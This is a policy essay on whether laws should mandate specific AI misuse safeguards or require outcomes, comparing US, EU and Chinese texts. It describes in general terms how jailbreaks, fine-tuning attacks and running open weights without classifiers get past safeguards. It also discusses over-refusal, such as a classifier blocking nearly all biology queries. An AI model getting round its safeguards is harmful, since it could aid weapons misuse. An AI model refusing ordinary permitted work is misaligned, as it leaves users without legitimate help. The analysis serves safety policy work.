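# Whether mandating specific AI safeguards such as refusal training locks in fragile defenses

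## Refusals, classifiers, data filtering and the dispute over mandating them

An AI safeguard is any measure that makes an AI model harder to misuse. It can be part of the model's training, part of the software around the model, or a limit on who may use it. The debate over safeguards mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a few serious kinds of misuse: help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks. Developers have adopted many of their safeguards voluntarily. Legislators now have to decide whether to require specific safeguards or to set a level of safety and let developers choose how to reach it.

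Three safeguards come up repeatedly. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, lists all three as example measures.

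### One request and what stands in its way

Suppose someone with little laboratory training asks a chatbot for help producing a dangerous virus. The developer's first chance to prevent that help comes before the model is trained. A language model learns from an enormous collection of text in a phase called pretraining, and the developer can filter that text beforehand, removing, for instance, the virology papers most useful to a weapon-maker. If the filtering works, the model knows too little to help much, however the person phrases the question.

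According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research on AI risks, filtering at this scale is expensive, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. A paper that would help someone make a weapon may also help someone develop vaccines. Developers of specialized biological models have had a narrower problem, and filtering has become their usual choice. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include humans, other animals and plants), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

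If the chatbot does have the knowledge, refusal training is the next obstacle. Pretraining alone does not train a model to treat a dangerous question differently from any other, so developers train it further on demonstrations of good answers and on human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and the training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, to make highly rated outputs more likely. For a request like this one, the highly rated output is a refusal. In adversarial training, a refinement of this method, developers also create attacks against the model and train it to refuse them. All this training changes when the model reveals what it knows about viruses, but is not designed to erase that knowledge.

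Developers can also vary how strict a model's refusals are from user to user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra, one of the company's most capable models, so that its refusals can become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. For these users, the model declines more "dual-use" requests, meaning those that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

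Classifiers screen the live conversation. An input classifier reads the request and an output classifier reads the answer, so an innocent-looking question can still be blocked if the answer turns out to be dangerous. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company builds one such system. Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted from protected content, produces training examples from those rules, and trains a small model on the examples. When that classifier fires on a request to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, which answers instead.

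OpenAI backs these up with slower measures, including searching past activity for signs of misuse and banning the accounts involved. The company reasons that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It therefore worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer than about persistent probing, which gives the other layers time to act. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and it applies to novices. An expert who lacks one piece of information might need only one answer, and the company is preparing separate scenarios for experts who pursue novel pathogens.

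In the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) compare layered safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a harmful request gets through only where the holes line up. Layering is most reassuring when the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, but an attacker who studies them all can look for requests that get past every layer.

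### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks and open weights

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have prevented. The attacker changes only the words or images that go in. Jailbreaks are possible partly because refusal training relies on examples, and no set of examples covers every way of phrasing a request. They are also possible because language models, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out, have no separate channels for instructions and the material they are supposed to work on, and receive both as one stream of text. The most valuable jailbreak for an attacker is a universal one, a single method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, because the attacker doesn't have to start over with each question.

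As long as the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or the classifier, and the repair reaches every user at once.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually to suit it to some task. A fine-tuning attack uses this training to remove the model's safeguards. Some companies let customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's servers, and NIST advises them to consider when that is appropriate, since it can weaken refusals. The company still controls the service in this case, but it has no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download, run and alter.

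Classifiers, refusal training and data filtering offer different protection once someone has downloaded a model's weights. A classifier is a separate program, so that person can run the model without it. Refusals are part of the weights, but an attacker with some computing power and examples of the model complying can train them away without anyone's permission. Data filtering leaves the model without the relevant knowledge, so an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes experiments that measure the computing power needed to restore a filtered capability.

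Developers also cannot take back open weights once they release them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will stop casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can still find the model elsewhere or keep their own copy. The same would be true of weights stolen from a company that never meant to publish them. The report estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Yet outsiders often cannot tell which safeguards open-weight models have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed developers' documentation and found little reporting on most kinds of technical safeguard, and generally none on resistance to tampering.

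### Attack success and false refusals

One measure of how well a safeguard works is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. If testers try 200 attacks and 10 work, the rate is 5 percent.

That figure means little without the conditions of the test. A static test uses a fixed set of questions or known attacks. In an adaptive attack, which is usually a harder test, the attacker targets the particular defense, often after seeing how it responds. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and may also repeat the same mistake, but the arithmetic shows why OpenAI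 reports one of its tests by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed, with the model passing only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

The other number is the rate of false refusals, which is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or declines. It tends to rise as attack success falls. To see why, suppose a classifier scores each biology question from 0 to 100 by how dangerous it looks, and the developer picks the score at which blocking begins. The system receives 100,000 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones a day, and it answers any harmful question that the classifier misses.

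| Blocking begins at a score of | Harmful questions answered | Attack success rate | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 of 100 | 30% | 500 |
| 50 | 5 of 100 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 20 | 1 of 100 | 1% | 30,000 |

The scores of harmful and harmless questions overlap, so catching more of the harmful ones also means blocking more harmless ones. Harmless questions are so much more common that they make up nearly everything the classifier blocks. In the middle row, only about one blocked question in 54 is harmful. Refusal training involves the same choice, but the cutoff is part of the model's own behavior.

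Harmless and harmful questions do overlap in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about that work might look much like a question about poison. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it chose something like the bottom row of the table and blocked almost all biology queries, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. By August 2026 it had rewritten the rules for the classifier and retrained it, and in its tests about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

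So the trade-off applies to any given classifier, but a better one can improve on it. The best evidence comes from tests that report both attack success and refusal rates. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reports both, and the combination of input and output defenses with the lowest attack success did not get that result by refusing more often. Anthropic's announcement is less informative. It gives a figure for the convenience that users gained, but for harmful and dual-use research questions it offers only the company's assurance that the new classifier is still generally triggered.

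### The dispute

A law can deal with all this in two quite different ways. A technique mandate requires a named method, whatever it achieves: developers must, say, train their models to refuse. An outcome duty requires a level of safety and leaves the method to the developer. (Official texts mix the two and add other kinds of rule.)

Opponents of mandating specific techniques argue that attackers routinely defeat current methods and will keep doing so, while laws change slowly. If a statute named refusal training, developers would keep investing in it and could cite it as proof of compliance even after it had stopped offering much protection. Opponents would prefer a law that requires a result, so that developers can replace a method as soon as it fails.

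Opponents of outcome duties reply that no one can yet reliably determine, before release, whether a model meets a required level of safety. They argue that such a duty could be enforced only after something had gone wrong, and that until then developers would be accountable only to themselves. An inspector can at least check for a named safeguard in advance.

Both sides can find support in the same documents. NIST calls existing safeguards "often brittle" but still recommends a list of them and leaves the choice to developers. Bengio and colleagues observe that many company measures are voluntary, which may make them more adaptable but may also be a limitation, since companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. Companies do not oppose all regulation. In a September 2026 policy statement, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules based on a model's capabilities and backed a California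 bill on safeguards against biological threats involving AI.

How the law settles this matters most for harms that are rare and severe. With a common harm such as online fraud, a regulator who has chosen badly will find out from victims' complaints and banks' losses, and can change the rule. Biological attacks are too rare to provide that feedback. Even if the chance of one were 26 percent a year, a decade would pass without an attack about one time in twenty, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence that the safeguards had worked. Regulators can learn something from near misses, though a company can report only the attempts it notices. In 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its models for biological research possibly relevant to weapons, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

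Users, meanwhile, see false refusals every day, and they complain or leave. Developers therefore face constant pressure to loosen their safeguards but get hardly any evidence of whether those safeguards are still tight enough. A legally required technique could stop working years before anyone had reason to replace it. If the law instead required developers to achieve an outcome, the first clear proof of a violation might be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

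## What counts as mandating a technique in US, EU and Chinese texts

Safety rules can take forms other than technique mandates and outcome duties. In the earlier case, someone with little laboratory training asks a chatbot for help producing a dangerous virus. A legislature that wanted to prevent this could choose any of the five rules below.

| Kind of rule | The requirement | When the developer is in breach |
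|---|---|---|
| Technique mandate | Train the model to refuse requests for help producing dangerous viruses. | It skips the training. |
| Test-score rule | The model must refuse at least 95 percent of an official list of questions about producing dangerous viruses. | The model scores 94 percent. |
| Outcome duty | The model must not give a novice substantial help producing a dangerous virus, even if the novice attacks its safeguards. | It releases a model that gives such help. |
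| Process duty | Write a plan for assessing and reducing this risk, follow it, and review it every year. | It has no plan, or ignores the one it has. |
| Liability for harm | Pay for the damage if someone uses the model to produce a dangerous virus and reasonable safeguards would have prevented it. | A court decides, after the damage. |

An inspector could check compliance with the technique mandate from the developer's training records. The developer would comply even if the first jailbreak anyone tried got past the model's refusals. The test-score rule measures the model's behavior, but only on the listed questions, and a developer who knows roughly what is on the list can train the model for it.

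The outcome duty covers any way a user might ask the model for help, which makes it attractive but hard to apply. Someone has to decide how much help counts as substantial and how skilled and persistent an attacker to assume, so two competent testers could reach different verdicts on the same model.

The effect of a process duty depends largely on whether the regulator can reject a bad plan. If it can't, a developer can comply by following a bad plan. If it can, the regulator has to judge whether the planned safeguards would work, which is much the same judgment an outcome duty requires. Liability puts no obligation on the developer before harm occurs. It works through the fear of having to pay, but an epidemic could cost far more than any developer could pay.

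Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation* offers a way to choose among some of these. It sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in: planning, acting or output. A process duty applies to planning, a technique mandate to acting, and a test-score rule or outcome duty to output. Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring a technology makes sense where companies are alike enough for one method to suit them all, and that requiring an output makes sense where the government can measure it. Where companies differ and the output is hard to measure, they think requiring companies to plan may be the better choice. In food safety, one of their cases, processors have to work out where in production contamination could occur and then monitor those points.

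Safeguards against biological misuse seem to fit the food safety pattern. Nobody can count the attacks a safeguard prevented, and a specialized protein model, an open-weight chatbot and a chatbot on a company's own servers need different protection. But the analogy is weaker on incentives. A food processor loses customers if its products make people ill, so the plan also serves its own interest. An AI developer's customers mostly notice false refusals, which gives the developer a reason to loosen its safeguards.

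Whether a clause mandates a technique is often a matter of degree. "Filter the training data" names a technique, but a developer could comply by using a keyword list, a classifier or a team of biologists, and could switch between them. "Remove every document containing one of these 10,000 words" leaves the developer much less choice. The degree also depends on what happens to a developer who does something else. A deviation clause makes the named technique a default, because the developer can replace it with another measure that meets the same objective. A list of examples in voluntary guidance binds developers even less.

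Some clauses that look like technique mandates only require a behavior. For example, "The model must refuse requests for help with weapons" does not require refusal training, although most developers would use it to comply.

### NIST's draft guidance in the United States

The second draft of NIST's voluntary guidance on misuse, from January 2025, sets seven objectives, which NIST defines as target outcomes. They include measuring misuse risk and mitigating it before deployment. Under each objective, NIST suggests practices, recommends ways to carry them out, and lists documents that could show whether a company had done so. A company can use other practices, in which case NIST suggests that it keep similar records and explain why its choice works at least as well.

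The practices on safeguards are mostly about evidence. Practice 5.1 advises developers to implement safeguards in proportion to the risk and to establish that they work before relying on them. Much of the evidence would come from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. According to Practice 4.2, the testers should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker could, and should have incentives to succeed. If they have less time or expertise than the attacker, the developer can compensate by making their task easier, for example by giving them more access to the model. If the risk is still too high with the safeguards in place, the developer should decide whether to change or delay the deployment. All of this applies equally to any safeguard the developer picks.

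The named techniques are in Appendix B, a table of example mitigations. Besides data filtering, refusal training and classifiers, it lists training that makes safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, "unlearning" methods that reduce what a finished model knows, limits on who can use the riskiest features, and staged release. NIST says the table is not exhaustive and warns that such measures vary widely in effectiveness. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST gives refusal training as its example of a brittle safeguard.

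The draft is therefore hard to read as an endorsement of refusal training, let alone a mandate. But a legislature can write voluntary guidance into a statute, a government agency can put it into a contract, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. The effect would depend on which part of the draft the lawmaker or agency adopted. A contract that copied the seven objectives would impose something like an outcome duty, possibly one that no developer could meet in full, since NIST concedes in a footnote that the state of the science may put some objectives completely out of reach. A contract that turned Appendix B's suggestions into requirements would mandate techniques.

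The draft's status since then is not very clear. NIST announced it on January 15, 2025, in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and invited comments until March 15. On January 20, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the draft cites as part of its legal basis. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as still an active initiative in August 2025.

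NIST's later publications cover other topics. In January 2026, its AI center published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft on running automated benchmark tests of language models and invited comments on it. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. Its definition of these incidents excludes actions directed by an attacker, and therefore most misuse.

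The most recent document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened a comment period from November 24 to February 22 on a draft about evaluating uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST recently adopted.) A good measure of uplift would help a regulator decide which models need safeguards, and would be close to essential for enforcing an outcome duty, but it would not determine which safeguards a developer should use. The January 2025 draft still seems to be NIST's most detailed guidance on that question, and binding duties on developers have come from the states instead.

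### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's binding text is the AI Act. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, but the article doesn't specify which safeguards the model must have.

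A separate document, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what a provider commits to by signing. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other means. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

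A company must comply with the Act whether or not it signs the Code. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to enforce the Act's duties on these providers. It can demand information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A signatory that departed from the Code would lose its most convenient proof of compliance, and the Commission would then have to consider whether the company had met the Act's requirements in some other way.

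In Measure 5.1 of the Code, signatories commit to appropriate safeguards against misuse. These must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the text gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of that pressure. Signatories must also take into account how they release the model, so the same technique can satisfy the measure for one product and fail it for another. A classifier that blocks questions about viruses might be enough, with other measures, for a chatbot on the company's servers, but it would do little for an open-weight model.

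The list of examples that follows includes data filtering, screening inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The entry on data filtering gives the example of data that might teach a model bad habits, such as misreporting its own reasoning, rather than data about dangerous biology. More speculative entries include techniques that would give quantitative guarantees about a model's behavior, and the last entry covers other emerging methods. A signatory doesn't have to use anything on the list, and using all of it would not be enough if the result was fragile.

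Measure 5.1 is therefore an outcome duty, but it sets no numerical threshold. Signatories decide what "sufficiently" means, within some constraints. For each major risk, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. An appendix lists risks that every signatory must cover, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Signatories must then justify why a model at a given tier is acceptable with its safeguards in place. The justification must leave a safety margin, partly in case attackers get around the safeguards. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable may not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

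In the virus case, a company might define its highest tier as starting when a model can guide a novice through most of the laboratory work. If a new model reached that tier, the company would have to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable under the standard it had written itself, even after allowing a margin for undiscovered jailbreaks.

Signatories also have procedural duties, which are meant to stop them from judging their own safeguards too generously. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe all the safety mitigations, explain how they fulfill Measure 5.1, and set out their limitations. It must also include the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that the office can interpret the results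 for itself. Once the model is on the market, outside evaluators normally get free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company that reported only that it had trained its model to refuse questions about viruses would not meet these terms, because it would also have to explain why the refusals were robust enough.

For security, meaning protection against theft of the model or unauthorized access to it, the Code does name techniques. Measure 6.2 refers signatories to a list of specific measures in an appendix. A signatory may depart from many of them, for instance because its computers or organization are unusual, if it puts in place alternatives that achieve the same objectives. It must then justify those alternatives in its report to the AI Office. If the appendix named one way of controlling who can copy a model's weights and a company found a better one,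 the company could switch without waiting for anyone to amend the Code.

The Code is more specific about theft than about misuse. This may be because computer security is an old field with many settled practices, while safeguards against misuse are new and changing. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's recitals that finding the most effective methods is still "an evolving challenge". They also write that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and that a provider who achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should receive credit for it.

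The list of examples in Measure 5.1 probably affects how companies describe their safeguards more than which ones they use. The examples are so broad that they cover nearly every safeguard in current use, and a company has to show that its choice is robust whether or not it is listed. The list could still contribute to lock-in, because a compliance department choosing between a listed safeguard and an unlisted one will tend to prefer the one the AI Office will recognize.

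### China's standard for generative AI services

The Chinese text is much more specific. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is a national standard that replaced looser guidance when it took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. It covers companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public through an app or a programming interface. Companies that only publish a model's weights for download arguably fall outside its definitions.

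The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but providers have less choice in practice. China requires services that could shape public opinion to undergo a safety assessment and file with the authorities, and the standard's introduction lists supporting filing, testing and evaluation among its purposes. A company that wants its filing to go smoothly therefore has good reason to treat the recommendations as requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

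Several clauses mandate techniques. Under section 4.2.1, a provider must filter all its training data before use to remove "illegal and unhealthy" information, a category that ranges from inciting subversion to breaching privacy. The section suggests filtering with keywords, classification models and manual spot checks, but allows other methods. A separate rule bars providers from collecting data from any website where more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy.

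Section 6.5 requires providers to screen what users type, using "keywords, classification models, and other means", and to set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. Classification models are what this debate calls classifiers, so this requirement is probably the closest any of the three texts comes to mandating a particular safeguard. For models that run on a user's phone or computer, section 6.7 requires a security module that checks the model's output with keyword libraries or similar technology.

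The rule on refusals is different because it requires a behavior but no particular way of producing it. Section 5.2 requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal and unhealthy information, and to answer all others. Section 5.1 lists fine-tuning a model on safety examples, the usual way to teach refusals, only as one of the measures that a provider "may" adopt.

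Jailbreaks often work by making a harmful request look harmless. Because of the word "obviously", the section, read literally, would require the model to answer such disguised requests. The drafters can't have intended that, since section 5.3 separately requires providers to monitor inputs for malicious attacks, but the wording suggests they were thinking mainly of people who ask prohibited questions openly.

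The standard's test-score rules are in section 5.2 and in Appendix B, which describes how to assess compliance.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10 percent of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand and again with software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
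| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90 percent figure is also in the main text, but the others appear only in the appendix. The appendix's title marks it as "for reference", so a provider that missed one of those figures could argue that it had still met the standard. That argument would be risky with an official who was using the appendix as a checklist.

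The 90 percent rule applies to "model-generated content", which a note in section 5.1 defines as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider therefore shouldn't be able to pass by putting a strong output classifier around a badly behaved model. The standard doesn't explicitly mandate safety training, but it is hard to meet without it.

The last row of the table is a cap on false refusals, which neither NIST's draft nor the EU chapter has. The cap stops a provider from passing the refusal test with a model that declines everything. Its test questions must cover topics including China's political system, history and culture, gender, age, occupation and health. They would probably include a few medical questions, but no rule requires questions about laboratory biology, where false refusals have been a particular problem for developers such as Anthropic.

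Assessors draw the questions from banks that must hold at least 2,000 questions for the general test of answers and 500 for each of the two refusal tests. The appendix calls for updating these banks at least once a month, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords at least once a week. The contents of the test can therefore change quickly, but its format remains static, and the scoring procedure doesn't call for adaptive attacks.

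### The risks missing from the Chinese list

All of these tests refer to Appendix A, a list of 31 safety risks. Eight are violations of what the standard calls the socialist core values, such as inciting separatism and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of individual rights, such as defamation. The remaining two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. The list does not mention chemical weapons, biological weapons or cyberattacks.

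An assessor could put a question about making a virus under a broader heading, such as "endangering national security", endangering another person's health, or content that other laws prohibit, but nothing requires them to include one. The refusal bank must contain at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination, and it could meet that minimum without any questions about weapons. Even if ten of the 300 sampled questions were about weapons, a model could answer all ten and still pass.

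The pass marks for training data have a similar limitation. A company that trains on a billion documents can pass the manual check even if 4 percent of them, or 40 million, are unacceptable. That may be good enough for crude insults, since a few more or fewer make little difference to how a model behaves. But the technical papers most useful to a weapon-maker would be a tiny fraction of the collection, so a filter could miss all of them without visibly affecting the score.

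China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document published in September 2024, covers the use of AI to launch cyberattacks and the possibility that it could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that developers exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training, which is data filtering aimed at the risk that GB/T 45654-2025 leaves out. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, lists the loss of control over knowledge about these weapons as a separate risk.

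The framework fills the gap in the list of risks but not in the tests. It is high-level guidance, without the sample sizes and pass marks that make compliance with the national standard easy to check. A provider preparing its filing must include a minimum number of questions on regional discrimination, but there is no such minimum for pathogens.

### Which rules could lock a technique in

A rule can lock in a fragile technique only if it names the technique, binds the developer, and allows no substitute. NIST's draft names many techniques but is not binding. Measure 5.1 of the EU Code carries legal weight through the AI Act, but the techniques it names are examples. Measure 6.2 commits signatories to named measures, but it allows deviations from many of them and concerns model theft rather than jailbreaking.

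The premise that rules name techniques is largely true of the Chinese standard. Providers must filter their data and screen their users' inputs, and no general clause lets them substitute other measures. They can choose how to filter, and can combine keywords and classifiers with other means of screening. A company could therefore switch to a much better classifier immediately, but it could not drop input screening even if it had found a better way to protect the model.

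None of the three texts requires refusal training, the technique that critics of mandates mention most often. The Chinese standard requires refusals and measures them with a score on a set of questions. A provider can replace its training method at any time but has to keep passing the test, so any risk of lock-in there comes more from the test than from the method.

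## The argument that naming a technique freezes it

Critics of technique mandates fear that a law will keep developers on a weak safeguard when they could be using a better one. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The rule names a technique and binds developers to use it.
2. The requirement stays in force after better techniques exist.
3. The technique is fragile, so attackers can defeat it at a cost they can afford.
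4. Complying displaces better protection instead of adding to it.

If all four hold, the public is less safe than it would have been if the law had never named the technique. If any one of them fails, the argument is much weaker. For example, if a law required refusal training for decades after attackers had learned to defeat it, but developers kept adding better safeguards of their own, the law would waste some money without making anyone less safe. If the law did displace better safeguards, but the regulator replaced the requirement within six months, the damage would be brief.

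The Chinese standard partly satisfies the first premise, while NIST's draft and Measure 5.1 of the EU Code do not. A technique's fragility depends on measured attack success rates, which vary widely between safeguards. The other two premises, about lasting requirements and displaced protection, concern the behavior of regulators and companies, and other fields have decades of experience with both.

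### How a requirement could freeze a technique

The most obvious way that naming a technique could freeze it is that legal requirements are slow to revise. Amending a statute takes a legislative majority, and amending an agency's rule usually involves a proposal, a comment period and sometimes a lawsuit, while attackers can use a new jailbreak without anyone's approval. But slow revision explains only why an old requirement stays in force. Developers can still go beyond it, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why they wouldn't.

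One such reason is that a mandate can divert money from other safeguards. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million a year on safeguards against misuse, including $3 million on refusal training. A new law then requires it to spend $5 million on refusal training, including records for inspectors. If the total stays at $10 million, the extra $2 million has to come from classifiers, monitoring or research. The loss depends on how much the law requires beyond what the developer would have done anyway. Refusal training is already common practice, so a law that only required its use would probably displace very little.

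Legal protection may matter more, especially for rare and severe harms. After an attack, a developer's lawyers would want to show that the company had taken reasonable care, which is easy if it used a safeguard named in a statute. If it chose a newer safeguard that might work better, it would have to justify that choice, probably to a judge with no background in machine learning. The protection is only partial, because American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care and not as a complete defense.

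If a rule requires a certain score, developers can also train to the test. A company that knows the topics in an official question bank can write thousands of similar questions and train its model on them until it passes. The model may still be no better at handling a jailbreak, and the engineers could have spent the time on something else.

Companies that already use a technique may help write the standard that requires it. The requirement costs them little and burdens competitors whose products work differently. In their 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, for example, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argue that eastern producers of high-sulfur coal joined environmentalists in backing a rule that made new power plants clean their exhaust no matter how clean their coal was, which removed much of the advantage of low-sulfur coal from the West.

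Interested parties have tried to shape NIST's draft. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second version. The think tank TechFreedom (2024) complained that in the first version NIST told developers of open models to add safeguards without comparing the risks of those models with the risks of closed models or other digital technologies. This is ordinary lobbying, and neither case shows a company getting its own technique onto NIST's list.

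### Password rules, 2004 to 2025

A familiar example of a frozen safeguard is the rule that makes a website reject a long password because it has no capital letter or symbol. Security specialists call this a composition rule. In June 2004 NIST endorsed such rules in Special Publication 800-63, its guidance to federal agencies on checking people's identity online. In an appendix, NIST estimated that requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters added 6 bits to a password's strength. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs, so 6 bits would mean 64 times as many.

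NIST required agencies to meet a target for how hard passwords were to guess, but it did not mandate composition rules. Agencies could earn credit toward the target with those rules, with longer passwords, or by checking passwords against a dictionary. But composition rules were easy to program and audit, and they were common far beyond the government. Bill Burr, the 2004 guidance's main author, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had found hardly any data on real passwords when he wrote it.

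The data became available in December 2009, when a hacker stole about 32 million passwords from the company RockYou and they ended up online. In 2010 Matt Weir, Sudhir Aggarwal and colleagues tried to crack leaked passwords and found that NIST's estimates were a poor guide to how well passwords resisted attack. People were complying in predictable ways, such as putting the capital first and the digit last, and attackers could guess accordingly. A year later, Saranga Komanduri and colleagues compared several policies with about 5,000 participants. Requiring 16 characters of any kind produced less predictable passwords than requiring eight characters of mixed types, and by many measures users found it easier.

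NIST revised its guidance in December 2011 and August 2013, and still accepted composition rules both times. In June 2017 it told agencies that they "should not" impose them. The fourth revision, published in 2025, changed this to "shall not" and required at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection. NIST took 13 years to discourage composition rules and 21 to prohibit them, although researchers had published good evidence against them about seven years before the 2017 revision.

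Organizations outside the government were even slower. Kevin Lee, Sten Sjöberg and Arvind Narayanan checked 120 of the most popular English-language websites for a 2022 study and found that 54 still required particular types of characters in passwords. When NIST banned composition rules in 2025, the payment card industry's security standard still required both letters and numbers.

This is strong evidence that a requirement can outlast its justification. It also suggests that voluntary guidance doesn't avoid the problem, because NIST had no power over most of those websites. The evidence on displacement is weaker. People can only remember so much, so those who had to include symbols probably chose shorter passwords. Lee and colleagues also found that 71 of the 120 sites accepted all 40 of the very common passwords they tried, which a simple blocklist would have rejected. Some of those sites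 may have relied on composition rules instead, but others may have neglected security.

AI regulators could well be slower than NIST was, because researchers could study millions of stolen passwords to see how the password rule performed in practice. Nobody will have that many attempted biological attacks to study, and companies rarely publish the jailbreaks they detect.

### Sulfur scrubbers before and after 1990

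The password rule may have stopped people from inventing better methods, or only from adopting them. A study of power plants shows more precisely how a mandate affects innovation. Under a 1979 federal rule, new coal plants had to remove between 70 and 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, depending on the coal. Burning cleaner coal was not enough to comply, so in practice the rule required scrubbers, which remove the gas from a plant's exhaust. The Clean Air Act of 1990 instead capped power plants' total emissions and, from 1995, let companies trade allowances to emit.

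In his 2003 article *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, the economist David Popp combined counts of scrubber patents with data on individual plants to examine whether new patents made scrubbers cheaper to run or better at removing sulfur. Patent counts had peaked before trading began, so the mandate did not stop invention. But Popp found that the earlier patents had lowered operating costs, and he found no evidence that they had increased the share of sulfur removed. Patents from the 1990s did increase it.

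The incentives explain this fairly well. A plant that would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber emits 10,000 tons at 90 percent removal and 5,000 at 95 percent. The owner gained nothing from that improvement under the old rule, but under trading needed 5,000 fewer allowances, worth $750,000 a year at the late-1990s price of roughly $150 each.

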